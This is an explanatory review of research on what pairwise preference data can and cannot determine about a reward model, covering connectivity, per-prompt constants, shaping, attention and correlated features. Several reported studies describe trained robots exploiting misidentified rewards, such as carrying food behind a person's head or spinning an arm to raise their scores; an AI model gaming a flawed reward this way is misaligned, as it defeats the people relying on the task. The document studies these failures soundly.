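Pessimism doesn't make the learned reward unique, and it doesn't distinguish bad responses from unfamiliar ones. If the first weight had been +1, response 1 would have been the best of the four, and the pessimistic policy would still have avoided it. The exact calculation also depends on fixed features. For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues point to approximations, including the common practice of penalising a chatbot for moving far from its starting model, and their analysis offers a rationale for that practice.

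### Connectivity

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a measure of coverage called connectivity, which compares the training pairs with the responses on which the developer will use the reward. Take any two reward functions f and g that the model could represent, and form the ratio

(average squared disagreement about reward differences on the training pairs) / (variance of f − g over the responses in use)

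The variance is over responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, so a constant that f or g adds to every response to a prompt has no effect. Connectivity, written λ_conn, is the smallest value of this ratio over all choices of f and g. It is zero if two rewards can agree on every training pair and still differ where the developer will use them. A small positive value means they can nearly agree on the training pairs and still differ a lot in use.

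When each of m responses has its own reward and all are equally likely in use, connectivity equals m times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. This eigenvalue is known as the Fiedler value, and it is zero when the graph is in separate pieces. For four responses, it gives the following:

| Comparisons | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| A–B and C–D, equally often | 0 |
| The same, but with 1% of comparisons between B and C | 0.04 |
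| A–B, B–C and C–D, equally often | 0.78 |
| All six pairs, equally often | 2.67 |

The second and last rows both pass the span test, but errors along the weak link between B and C can be much larger in the second.

For a linear reward, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix Σ after rescaling the features so that every direction varies equally in the responses in use. The rescaling makes connectivity depend on how the features vary in use. When 99% of pairs differ by (1, 1) and 1% by (1, 0), connectivity is about 0.005 if length and accuracy vary independently in use, but far higher if they move together there too. A larger class of models that includes the linear ones offers more choices of f and g, so its connectivity can only be the same or lower. Pukdee and colleagues therefore suggest the linear calculation, which takes little compute, as a warning of poor connectivity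 in any such class.

From this they derive a guarantee on accuracy, the share of pairs in use that the learned reward puts in the right order. For every positive number k,

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs whose true rewards differ by at least k) − DK/(k²λ_conn)

D is a constant, and K measures how flexible the model is relative to the amount of data. The guarantee assumes that the model class contains the true reward. A model orders a pair correctly if its error is smaller than the true reward difference, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. The average squared error is at most proportional to K/λ_conn, which limits the share of pairs with an error of k or more.

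If 90% of pairs have a margin of at least 1 and DK/λ_conn is 0.1, accuracy is guaranteed to be at least 80%. If the connectivity λ_conn is a tenth as large and k is unchanged, no level of accuracy is guaranteed.

### Tests with a known reward

Pukdee and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data, where they could compare the learned reward with the true one. They drew 16 random vectors, each with 128 numbers, and used them as both prompts and responses. A small neural network defined the true reward, and a network of the same design learned it from comparisons.

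One experiment tested the effect of margins by replacing the true rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible. The network then learned the order more accurately from few comparisons, especially for pairs whose true rewards were closest together. The advantage shrank with more data.

Pukdee and colleagues then varied the comparisons and kept the reward fixed. If preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently, the Bradley–Terry reward of a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability of being drawn as preferred to its probability of being drawn as rejected. So for any distribution of rejected responses, one can calculate a distribution of preferred responses that gives the same reward. They varied the rejected responses from nearly always very bad to nearly always very good. Connectivity was 3.28 when they chose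 rejected responses uniformly and peaked at 3.97 with a slight tilt towards bad ones. At the two extremes it fell to 0.033 and 0.006.

Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but it was not always good when connectivity was high. This is expected of a worst-case measure, because the two rewards that the data fail to separate may be nothing like the true one. The measure is also hard to compute for neural networks. Pukdee and colleagues searched for the worst f and g by gradient descent, which overestimates connectivity if it misses the worst pair. Repeated estimates varied by at most about 10% in the middle of the range, but by 96% and 44% at the extremes.

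In a further test, they chose rejected responses to maximise connectivity directly. This always raised connectivity, but it improved accuracy only when they scaled up the true reward to make the margins large. With small margins, the preferences were too noisy for better coverage to help.

The last artificial test shows that comparisons can determine a unique reward that still misdescribes the preferences. Pukdee and colleagues added circular preferences, raising the probability that A is chosen over B, B over C and C over A. No reward function can represent such a cycle, and they balanced the changes so that the best-fitting reward stayed the same. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the error in the learned rewards fell from 0.25 to 0.07, about as it did without the cycles. But the predicted choice probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared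 with 2.8 without cycles.

### Four preference datasets

For real data, Pukdee and colleagues froze Meta's open language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained only a linear reward head on its features. They used 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus heavily on safety, SHP contains replies to Reddit posts, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They tested every head on the same UltraFeedback pairs, labeled by another reward model, and averaged the results over five runs.

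| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity also had the lowest accuracy, despite their large margins. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between safety comparisons and general instructions. Within each half of the table, though, higher connectivity goes with lower accuracy. SHP has the highest connectivity but is nearly four points less accurate than UltraFeedback, which they attribute to UltraFeedback's larger margins. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly higher accuracy, although the 0.8-point difference is within the variation between runs.

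Such reversals are to be expected, because the accuracy bound depends on margins as well as connectivity. Connectivity also reflects only the worst-covered of the 4,096 feature directions, and the test pairs may hardly depend on that direction. A dataset could cover the other 4,095 directions well and still have very low connectivity.

The margins are also imperfect evidence, because they come from the learned rewards, whereas the theorem concerns the true ones. A reward difference of 10 implies that more than 99.99% of choices would go the same way, which is far more agreement than human annotators usually show. When the data are separable or nearly so, longer training inflates the margins, so some of the variation in that column may reflect how much training had scaled up each head's weights.

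The connectivity values are also hard to interpret in absolute terms. Pukdee and colleagues show in the appendix that connectivity equals 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution, yet the head trained and tested on UltraFeedback has a connectivity of less than 0.001. Sampling error could account for part of the gap, since 10,000 pairs give a poor estimate of the smallest of 4,096 eigenvalues. Until the cause is clear, it is safer to use the values to compare datasets roughly than to measure how much of the reward each one determines.

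## Ambiguities that more comparisons of the same kind cannot remove

Most of the ambiguities described so far come from narrow data, and a developer can remove them by collecting comparisons that vary in the missing directions. Others would remain even if annotators compared every pair of responses to every prompt an unlimited number of times.

### A constant for every prompt

Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt x. If we add a number c(x), which may differ between prompts, to the reward of every response to x, it cancels in every comparison, just as the bias of a reward head does. The choice probabilities stay the same, so no number of these comparisons can determine c(x). Adding c(x) also doesn't change the order of the responses to each prompt.

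The constant is also harmless when a developer trains a chatbot against the reward. Training usually maximises the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the policy that maximises this. It multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1. Adding c(x) to the rewards multiplies all the results by the same factor, which the division removes. If the starting model is equally likely to give A and B and β is 1, rewards of 1 and 0 lead to probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do rewards of 101 and 100. Direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on the same cancellation. The total is impractical to compute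 because it includes every possible response, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

The constant does matter when a decision depends on the level of the reward. A developer might send every answer with a reward below 0 to a human, or look for the prompts the chatbot handles worst. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) considers a policy that must serve a target population while guaranteeing a protected group a minimum welfare. If that minimum is a fixed score, adding a large enough constant to the protected group's rewards makes every policy meet it.

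According to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, the best-fitting reward is unique if the reward of one reference response is known. Setting that reward to zero for each prompt also gives a unique answer, but scores for different prompts are then comparable only if the reference responses are equally good. Knowing how strongly annotators prefer one response to another does not remove the ambiguity. Kaufmann and colleagues note that their method uses this information and still determines rewards only up to a shift.

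Absolute judgments help resolve these ambiguities. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each response's utility as normally distributed, with its own mean and standard deviation. Comparisons alone cannot identify these two quantities, but the probabilities that the utility exceeds two fixed thresholds can. Suppose a response exceeds a threshold of 1 in 50% of judgments and a threshold of 0 in 84%. The mean is 1, because a normally distributed utility exceeds its mean half the time. The standard deviation is also 1, because such a utility exceeds the point one standard deviation below its mean 84% of the time, and that point is 0.

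### Matching the data to the use

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) gives a formal test for whether an ambiguity matters. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce in unlimited amounts, and let g(R) be whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. To apply the test, one lists the changes to the reward that leave f the same and checks whether any of them changes g.

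Skalse and colleagues study an agent that moves from state to state and collects a reward at each step. Its return is the sum of these rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Potential shaping adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where h(s) can be any number for each state s but must be zero for states that end the episode. In the return, the h terms from consecutive steps cancel, leaving only −h of the starting state. All trajectories from the same start therefore shift by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. The per-prompt constant is the simplest case, with the prompt as the starting state and the whole response as a single step.

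Their main results for comparisons and demonstrations are as follows. "Noisy" comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and "noiseless" ones always favour the higher return.

| Unlimited data | What stays undetermined | Can this change the best behaviour in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of behaviour of any length | rewards for impossible steps | no |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | shaping with the same h at every start; rewards for unreachable steps | no |
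| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | at least the above, and the scale of the reward | yes, if outcomes are random |
| The policy of an expert who takes better actions more often | shaping; how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes | no |

The comparisons in the first row also determine the level of the reward, because some of them compare a single step with an empty stretch, whose return is zero. The thresholds above work the same way. Economists had already reached a similar result for demonstrations. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity in models of choice over time.

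The answers in the last column can change if the developer uses the reward in a different environment. Suppose an action leads to outcome 1 or outcome 2 with equal probability, and the expert's policy shows only that the action's average reward is 1. The outcomes could have rewards of 1 and 1, or 11 and −9. In a new environment where outcome 1 has probability 0.9, the first pair still averages 1, but the second averages 9. Skalse and colleagues prove that such data leave an action's average reward unconstrained wherever its outcome probabilities have changed. Noisy comparisons of trajectories avoid this problem for outcomes that can occur in training, because annotators see which outcome occurred, but they provide no information about outcomes that become possible only in the new environment.

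*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) follows the same two steps for comparisons with four possible answers. It first finds the rewards that produce the same answers, then examines which guarantees still hold. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward learned from comparisons can produce a useful policy, but using it to measure people's welfare takes further assumptions.

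### When a constant changes the best policy

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) examine comparisons between segments of behaviour with equal numbers of steps. The standard model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each segment's partial return, the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited data determine the set of best policies, which is a weaker requirement than determining the reward. They show that the standard model can fail even this in three cases.

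One case arises when episodes can differ in length. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, where the episode ends. Suppose that a roadblock costs 1 more, and that the agent can reach the goal in two clear steps or by a detour of five. Now add 2 to the reward of every step:

| | Original reward | With 2 added to every step |
|---|---|---|
| Segment of two clear steps | −2 | 2 |
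| Segment of two steps, one with a roadblock | −3 | 1 |
| Probability of preferring the clear segment | 73% | 73% |
| Return of the direct route | −2 | 2 |
| Return of the detour | −5 | 5 |
| Best policy | go straight to the goal | never reach the goal |

The constant cancels in the comparison because both segments have two steps, but it doesn't cancel between routes of different lengths. Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose "dramatically" in their experiments, and that without a fix the standard model performed very badly in such tasks, with both artificial and human preferences.

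The constant is harmless if all episodes from a given state have the same length, and Knox and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why researchers often force tasks to have a fixed length. Comparing segments of different lengths would determine the constant, which is why Skalse and colleagues' first row has no such ambiguity. A chatbot's response normally gets one score, so every episode has one step and the problem doesn't arise. If a developer scored each step of a solution and added up the scores, a constant added to each step's score could make the chatbot prefer longer or shorter solutions.

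Noiseless preferences also leave an ambiguity. Suppose a safe action gives 0, while a risky one gives either a win or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average if the win is worth 11 but worse if it is worth 9. Either way, annotators who never make mistakes prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, so the developer can't determine from their choices which action to take. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators would sometimes choose the safe outcome over the win, and the frequency of such choices would distinguish the two values. But these choices would occur only about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11 and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9, so identification in principle is of little practical use here. Identification also depends on annotators' errors following the formula exactly.

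Comparisons of single-step segments contain no information about the discount factor, γ. An agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 on the next step should wait if γ is above 0.5 and take the 1 if it is below, but single-step comparisons are the same in both cases. The developer has to supply γ separately.

Knox and colleagues propose replacing partial return with regret, which measures how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best ones. If preferences follow regret, unlimited comparisons are enough to identify the best policies in all three cases, because the best segments are exactly those with zero regret. This assumes that annotators can recognise the best action. The regret model predicted people's choices better than partial return did in a delivery game on a grid, but good moves may be much harder to recognise in other tasks.

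### Reward, attention and defaults

The span test assumes that the log-odds of a choice equal the reward difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, drops this assumption, so that even the reward difference between two responses that annotators have compared many times can be undetermined. In Xing's model,

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (reward of A − reward of B)

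The reward here is the value annotators would assign after considering everything relevant. Attention is a nonnegative number that is small when the difference between the responses is hard to notice. The default covers influences unrelated to this reward, such as the order of the responses or a familiar format. Attention and the default can both vary from pair to pair.

Suppose annotators choose A over B 62% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.5. At least three explanations fit:

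| Reward of A − reward of B | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the second row, A is far better but the difference is hard to see. In the third, B is better and A wins because of the default. More votes would estimate the 0.5 more precisely but would not show which explanation is correct. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces all the choice probabilities exactly. A larger reward model doesn't help, since it learns from the same probabilities.

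If attention is the same for every pair and all defaults are zero, the comparisons determine the reward up to scale and a constant. If we assume only that defaults are zero and attention isn't, the comparisons determine which response in each compared pair is better, but not by how much. Even then, a Bradley–Terry fit can get the order wrong. Xing gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%, because the difference between B and C is much easier to notice. The majority chooses the better response in every pair, but the best Bradley–Terry fit gives rewards of about 0.98, 1.11 and 0, which puts B above A.

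This failure can be detected in the data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, but in the example they add up to 2. Xing looked for such cycles in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was true (p = 0.008).

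The excess is small, and it was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06) when Xing counted ties as half wins. Differences in attention are only one possible cause, since combining annotators with different preferences can also produce cycles, as Dong and Yu (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. If one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The absence of cycles would not rule out defaults either, because if annotators give every response in a familiar format the same advantage, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly and the advantage becomes part of the learned reward.

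Response times can supply some of the information that choices lack. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle, with the true difference known to the experimenter each time. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size, with averages falling from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest difference. People may take longer over a chatbot's answers for other reasons, such as their length, so it is unclear how well this carries over to preference data.

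### Correlated utilities

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response one reward, but people differ, and someone who likes one response may be especially likely to like another. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) represents this with utilities that vary across people according to a joint normal distribution. It shows that with three or more responses, pairwise choices never determine the correlations between these utilities.

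Suppose three responses, A, B and C, have the same average utility. Each then wins half of its comparisons with either of the others, however their utilities are correlated. The correlations do affect how often each is chosen when people pick the best of all three. If the utilities are independent and equally variable, each response is chosen a third of the time. If A and B are near-copies that each person values almost identically, and C's utility is unrelated to theirs but just as variable, C is chosen about half the time and A and B about a quarter each.

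Pairwise comparisons are not enough to recover the averages and correlations of the utilities, even when the averages differ, because they provide fewer numbers than there are unknowns. Choice data can't reveal a shift common to all the utilities, or their overall scale, so both are fixed by convention. With three responses, this leaves four unknowns, two for the averages and two for the variances and correlations, but there are only three pairwise probabilities. Best-of-three choices add two more independent numbers. Together with the pairwise probabilities, they give the frequencies of all six possible rankings. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues recover both the averages and the correlations from these frequencies, then extend the proof to any number of responses.

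Pairwise data can identify average utilities if the developer assumes that utilities are independent with a known, equal spread, as the Bradley–Terry model in effect does. With best-of-three data, the developer can drop that assumption, but the proof still requires normally distributed utilities.

In experiments with artificial data, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues gave a model one person's ranking of four items and asked it to predict that person's choice between two others. When the items' utilities were equal on average but strongly correlated, a model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, while the same kind of model trained on pairs was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The model trained on pairs also learned correlations that didn't exist, and its starting values could affect what it learned, as they do for a linear learner with a null space.

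The gains on real ratings of films, jokes and sushi were modest. On one sushi dataset, best-of-three training reached 68% accuracy, compared with 66% for a model without correlations, and on most of the film data the two models were equally accurate. Modelling correlations helped more in choosing a menu. For a two-item sushi menu, the model without correlations chose two kinds of tuna. The best-of-three model chose tuna and sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals to people who like tuna less, and more of the test population found their favourite on that menu.

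The number of observations needed to estimate every correlation separately grows at least as fast as the square of the number of items. This is feasible for a sushi menu but not for a preference dataset with thousands of unique responses, where a model would have to infer correlations from shared features. Similarly, Raheja and Pochhi report that pairwise data cannot distinguish different types of annotators, but rankings of three or more responses may be able to. Developers who already collect rankings of four responses have some of this information, but they lose it if they split each ranking into six comparisons and treat them as independent.

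## Correlated features in preference datasets and what reward models learn from them

In most preference datasets, the better answers also tend to be longer, more formal or more heavily formatted. These features are seldom perfectly correlated, so a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons would still learn a separate weight for each. With the limited comparisons developers have, it can learn to reward length when the developer wanted accuracy.

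A reward model can favor longer answers because too few pairs in its training data vary length and accuracy separately. The data then barely constrain how the reward is divided between the two, so the weight on length is undetermined, or nearly so, and its value depends on noise or the starting weights. A reward model can also favor longer answers because it has learned from annotators who choose the longer of two equally accurate answers. In that case the weight on length is well determined but wrong for the developer's purpose.

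If the preference data leave the reward model's weight on length undetermined, a developer can collect pairs that compare a short accurate answer with a long inaccurate one. If the data do determine the weight, but it is wrong because annotators favor longer answers, such pairs only give a more precise estimate of that preference, and the developer has to change the labels or overrule them.

### Where the correlations come from

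Answers from one language model share a style. Suppose a dataset pairs answers from a large model with answers from a small one, and the large model's answers are more accurate, are longer and have more bullet points. All three features then differ together in nearly every pair, so the comparisons mostly determine only how strongly annotators prefer the large model's answers. Adding prompts doesn't help much to separate the features' effects if the same two models answer them.

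Some features are hard to separate no matter who writes the responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) that a complete response usually needs some elaboration, so responses that are both complete and succinct are rare. They also note that topic and tone are correlated, because prompts about work draw formal responses and casual prompts draw informal ones. Both responses to a prompt share its topic, so any reward for the topic alone cancels when they are compared. But the topic often changes what people want from a response. To learn how much people value a formal tone in casual conversation, a developer needs casual prompts with at least one formal response, and these are rare.

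The people who judge the replies can add another correlation, because in many projects they also write the prompts. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive replies full of jargon and like them. Their choices don't show whether other people would like jargon in replies to the same questions.

### How many pairs separate two features

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar calculate how quickly correlation reduces the number of informative pairs. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the differences between two responses in two features, both normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Assume that neither feature has a negative weight and that annotators always choose the response with the higher reward. If δ₁ and δ₂ have the same sign, one response is better in both respects and wins whatever the weights are. The choice depends on which feature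 matters more only if the signs differ, and the share of such pairs is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

To see why, write δ₂ as ρδ₁ + √(1 − ρ²)ε, where ε is an independent normal variable, and plot each pair as a point (δ₁, ε). The points form a round cloud. The lines δ₁ = 0 and δ₂ = 0 both pass through its centre and meet at an angle of arccos ρ. δ₁ and δ₂ have different signs in two opposite wedges, each with this angle. Together the wedges contain a share arccos(ρ)/π of the cloud, which equals the expression above.

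| Correlation ρ | Pairs on which the features disagree | Pairs that equal weights put in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 14.8% |
| 0.6 | 29.5% | 7.8% |
| 0.9 | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 1.1% |

The last column assumes true weights of 1/4 and 3/4 and a learner that has given both features 1/2. At a correlation of 0.9, this sizeable error lowers accuracy by only 3.6 points on held-out pairs drawn the same way, so a developer could easily miss it. The learner misranks about a quarter of the pairs on which the features disagree.

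If choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula instead, pairs in which both features favor the same response also carry some information, because the win rate depends on how much the responses differ in each feature. But the variance in the direction that trades one feature for the other is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the features. Estimating that trade-off to a given precision therefore takes roughly ten times as many comparisons at a correlation of 0.9 as at 0, and a hundred times as many at 0.99.

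### Correlated scores with correct labels

To test this on text, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, whose responses have scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and labelled the response with the higher reward in each pair as preferred, breaking ties at random. They then selected pairs to build four training sets of 15,000 comparisons, each with a different correlation between the pairs' differences in truthfulness and their differences in instruction-following. On these comparisons, they trained a small neural network to learn a reward from frozen Llama-3-8B features, without access to the scores.

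| Correlation in training | Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy on pairs where the scores disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Correlation explains only part of the gap between the columns. Even at a correlation of 0, accuracy is 4.8 points lower on the disagreeing pairs, presumably because an advantage in one score partly cancels a disadvantage in the other and leaves the rewards close together. Increasing the correlation lowers accuracy on these pairs further, from 64.5% to 57.8%, but lowers accuracy on the ordinary test by only 1.7 points.

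The labels followed the intended formula, so they cannot be the source of the wrong weights. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the error a statistical problem rather than a failure of identifiability, because unlimited data with the same correlation would have determined the weights. They also report a correlation of 0.63 between the two scores across all of UltraFeedback. If the score differences are as strongly correlated, the formula relating correlation to disagreement implies that the scores disagree on about 28% of pairs.

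Their other experiment includes a case in which the type of prompt and the annotator's objective are perfectly correlated. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, so nobody judged helpfulness on the provocative prompts. An extended version of the dataset adds synthetic labels for the missing combinations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used it to vary the share of 30,000 training examples in which the prompt matched the annotator's objective, then tested the reward models on mismatched examples.

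They compared three designs. The plain network receives the objective as an extra input. The two-headed network computes one set of features and has a separate output for each objective. The adversarial network is the two-headed network with a penalty added if its features reveal the objective.

| Matching examples in training | Plain | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
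| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial network was three points more accurate than the plain one when 10% of the examples were mismatched. Without any mismatched examples, all three networks did little better than guessing, and the adversarial network did worst. A better design can help a network learn more from a few informative examples, but it didn't help when there were none.

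### High test accuracy and bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was an early systematic study of what happens when a learner is trained on such a reward. Tien and colleagues used three simulated robot tasks with known true rewards. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. To get both good and bad runs, they made a robot trained on the true reward act at random some of the time. They used the true reward to label which run in each pair was better, trained a neural network reward model on the labels, and then trained a new robot on the learned reward.

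In the table below, each of the last three columns gives the result for a robot trained on the learned reward, followed by the result for one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Score under the learned reward | Score under the true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277 / 124 | −27 / 129 | 60% / 99% |
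| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47 / 248 | 1% / 97% |

The learned rewards ordered nearly all the unseen pairs correctly but scored the failing robots above the successful ones. The robots had learned to score highly on the reward, so the fault was in the reward.

The feeding task shows how collinearity can cause this. The true reward depends on the absolute distance between spoon and mouth. In most training runs the spoon approached from the front, where the signed distance (positive on one side of the mouth and negative on the other) changes together with the absolute distance. The two stop changing together only when the spoon is behind the person's head. The network learned the signed distance, so the robot could raise its score by carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

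In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force used. The inputs also included joint angles, angular velocities and the target's coordinates, which Tien and colleagues call distractors. Speed happened to correlate slightly with reward in the training runs, so the network gave it a small positive weight. This hardly changes how ordinary runs are ranked, but a robot can move far faster than anything in the data, and the trained arm folded up and spun. Removing the distractors greatly improved performance, which fell almost linearly with the number left in the input. In Feeding, removing distractors did not help, because the misleading feature was part of the true reward.

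More comparisons of the same kind helped in some tasks more than others. Tien and colleagues compared every pair of 40, 120 or 324 runs, which gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. As with rankings, these counts overstate the information in the data. Success in Feeding rose from 6% to 44% and then 60%, but in Itch Scratching it never exceeded 1.3%. In Reacher, success rose from 4% to 10%, while the average true reward fell from −13 to −43. The exception was HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs. With 52,326 comparisons, its learned reward scored the better robot far higher.

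The labels in these experiments were correct, so the failures occurred because the data did not fully determine the reward. When Tien and colleagues instead simulated an annotator who misordered about 3% of pairs, test accuracy stayed high but the robots did much worse. A small error in one target had a similar effect in the linear examples with nearly collinear features.

In another experiment, a reward model learned the wrong reward from correct labels. The preferences in the Feeding task depended partly on what happened to the food, but Tien and colleagues withheld that information from the reward model. Robots trained on the resulting reward carried the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. They succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the reward model had all the relevant features. A reward model that lacks a relevant feature puts weight on whatever correlates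 with it, and more comparisons of the same kind only reinforce the error.

### Runs that learn different goals

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) examined how often training goes wrong in six small grid tasks they built with misleading features. In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful agents in the data walk straight to the goal and stop there, so still water predicts success, even though the water settles wherever an agent stops. In the training data for the other three tasks, the goal is usually in one place, the correct door is usually in one wall, or the key is usually yellow, and the tests vary these features.

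In one experiment, 6 of 25 runs of the standard method failed. Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to reward models that learned the misleading goal, while the successful runs learned the right one. This suggests that the data left a weight undetermined, since a consistent bias in the labels should have pushed every run the same way. A new random seed can change both the starting weights and the sample of comparisons, so the result does not show which of them made the difference.

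More data made the results more stable, but slowly. In the simpler tasks, the standard method normally used 300 labelled comparisons. Some runs still failed with 900, and the method needed 1,500 before its results varied as little between runs as those of an alternative that used 300 and selected some of them itself. The alternative failed in 2 of 25 runs, but the evidence that it is better is weak (p = 0.08).

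### Length, format and jargon in language data

With real annotators, nobody knows the true reward, so a biased reward model could reflect either gaps in the data or the annotators' own taste. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closest to separating these two explanations. For each feature they studied, they took answers to about 100 questions and had a language model rewrite them to be longer, more structured, fuller of jargon, more agreeable to the user or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. The model then rewrote each result to remove the feature, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the majority preference with the choices of four reward models trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset.

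On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. The presence of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the models' choices, but the explanation differs by feature.

The reward models chose the more structured, list-like version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured. The models had apparently learned a preference that people actually have. If a developer considers that preference a mistake, better data coverage will not remove it.

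Jargon looks more like a case where the reward models failed to separate features. When only one of two training answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. In pairs rewritten to isolate jargon, people chose the answer with jargon only 20.9% of the time, while the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. A plausible explanation is that jargon accompanies expertise in ordinary answers, and the models learned to reward the jargon. However, the people who judged the rewritten pairs were not the original annotators, so different tastes could also contribute to the gap.

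People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. The correlation between length and human choices was about the same in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs, so an overall taste for long answers among the annotators doesn't easily explain the models' preference. Their preference may come from features that accompany length, or from the language models on which the reward models were built.

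The disagreement rates include some noise from the judges. On length, for example, agreement among the three judges averaged only 72%, where a two-to-one vote counts as 67%. The estimates are also rough because there are only about 100 pairs per feature.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 500 to 1,000 new examples per feature. For each example, they rewrote a rejected answer to contain the unwanted feature and kept the original chosen answer as the preferred one. This adds pairs in which the better answer lacks the feature, but it also teaches the model to penalise the feature.

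| Feature | Change in how often models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points |
| Jargon | −25.8 points | −17.0 points |
| Length | −15.2 points | −3.4 points |
| Structure | −10.0 points | +4.7 points |
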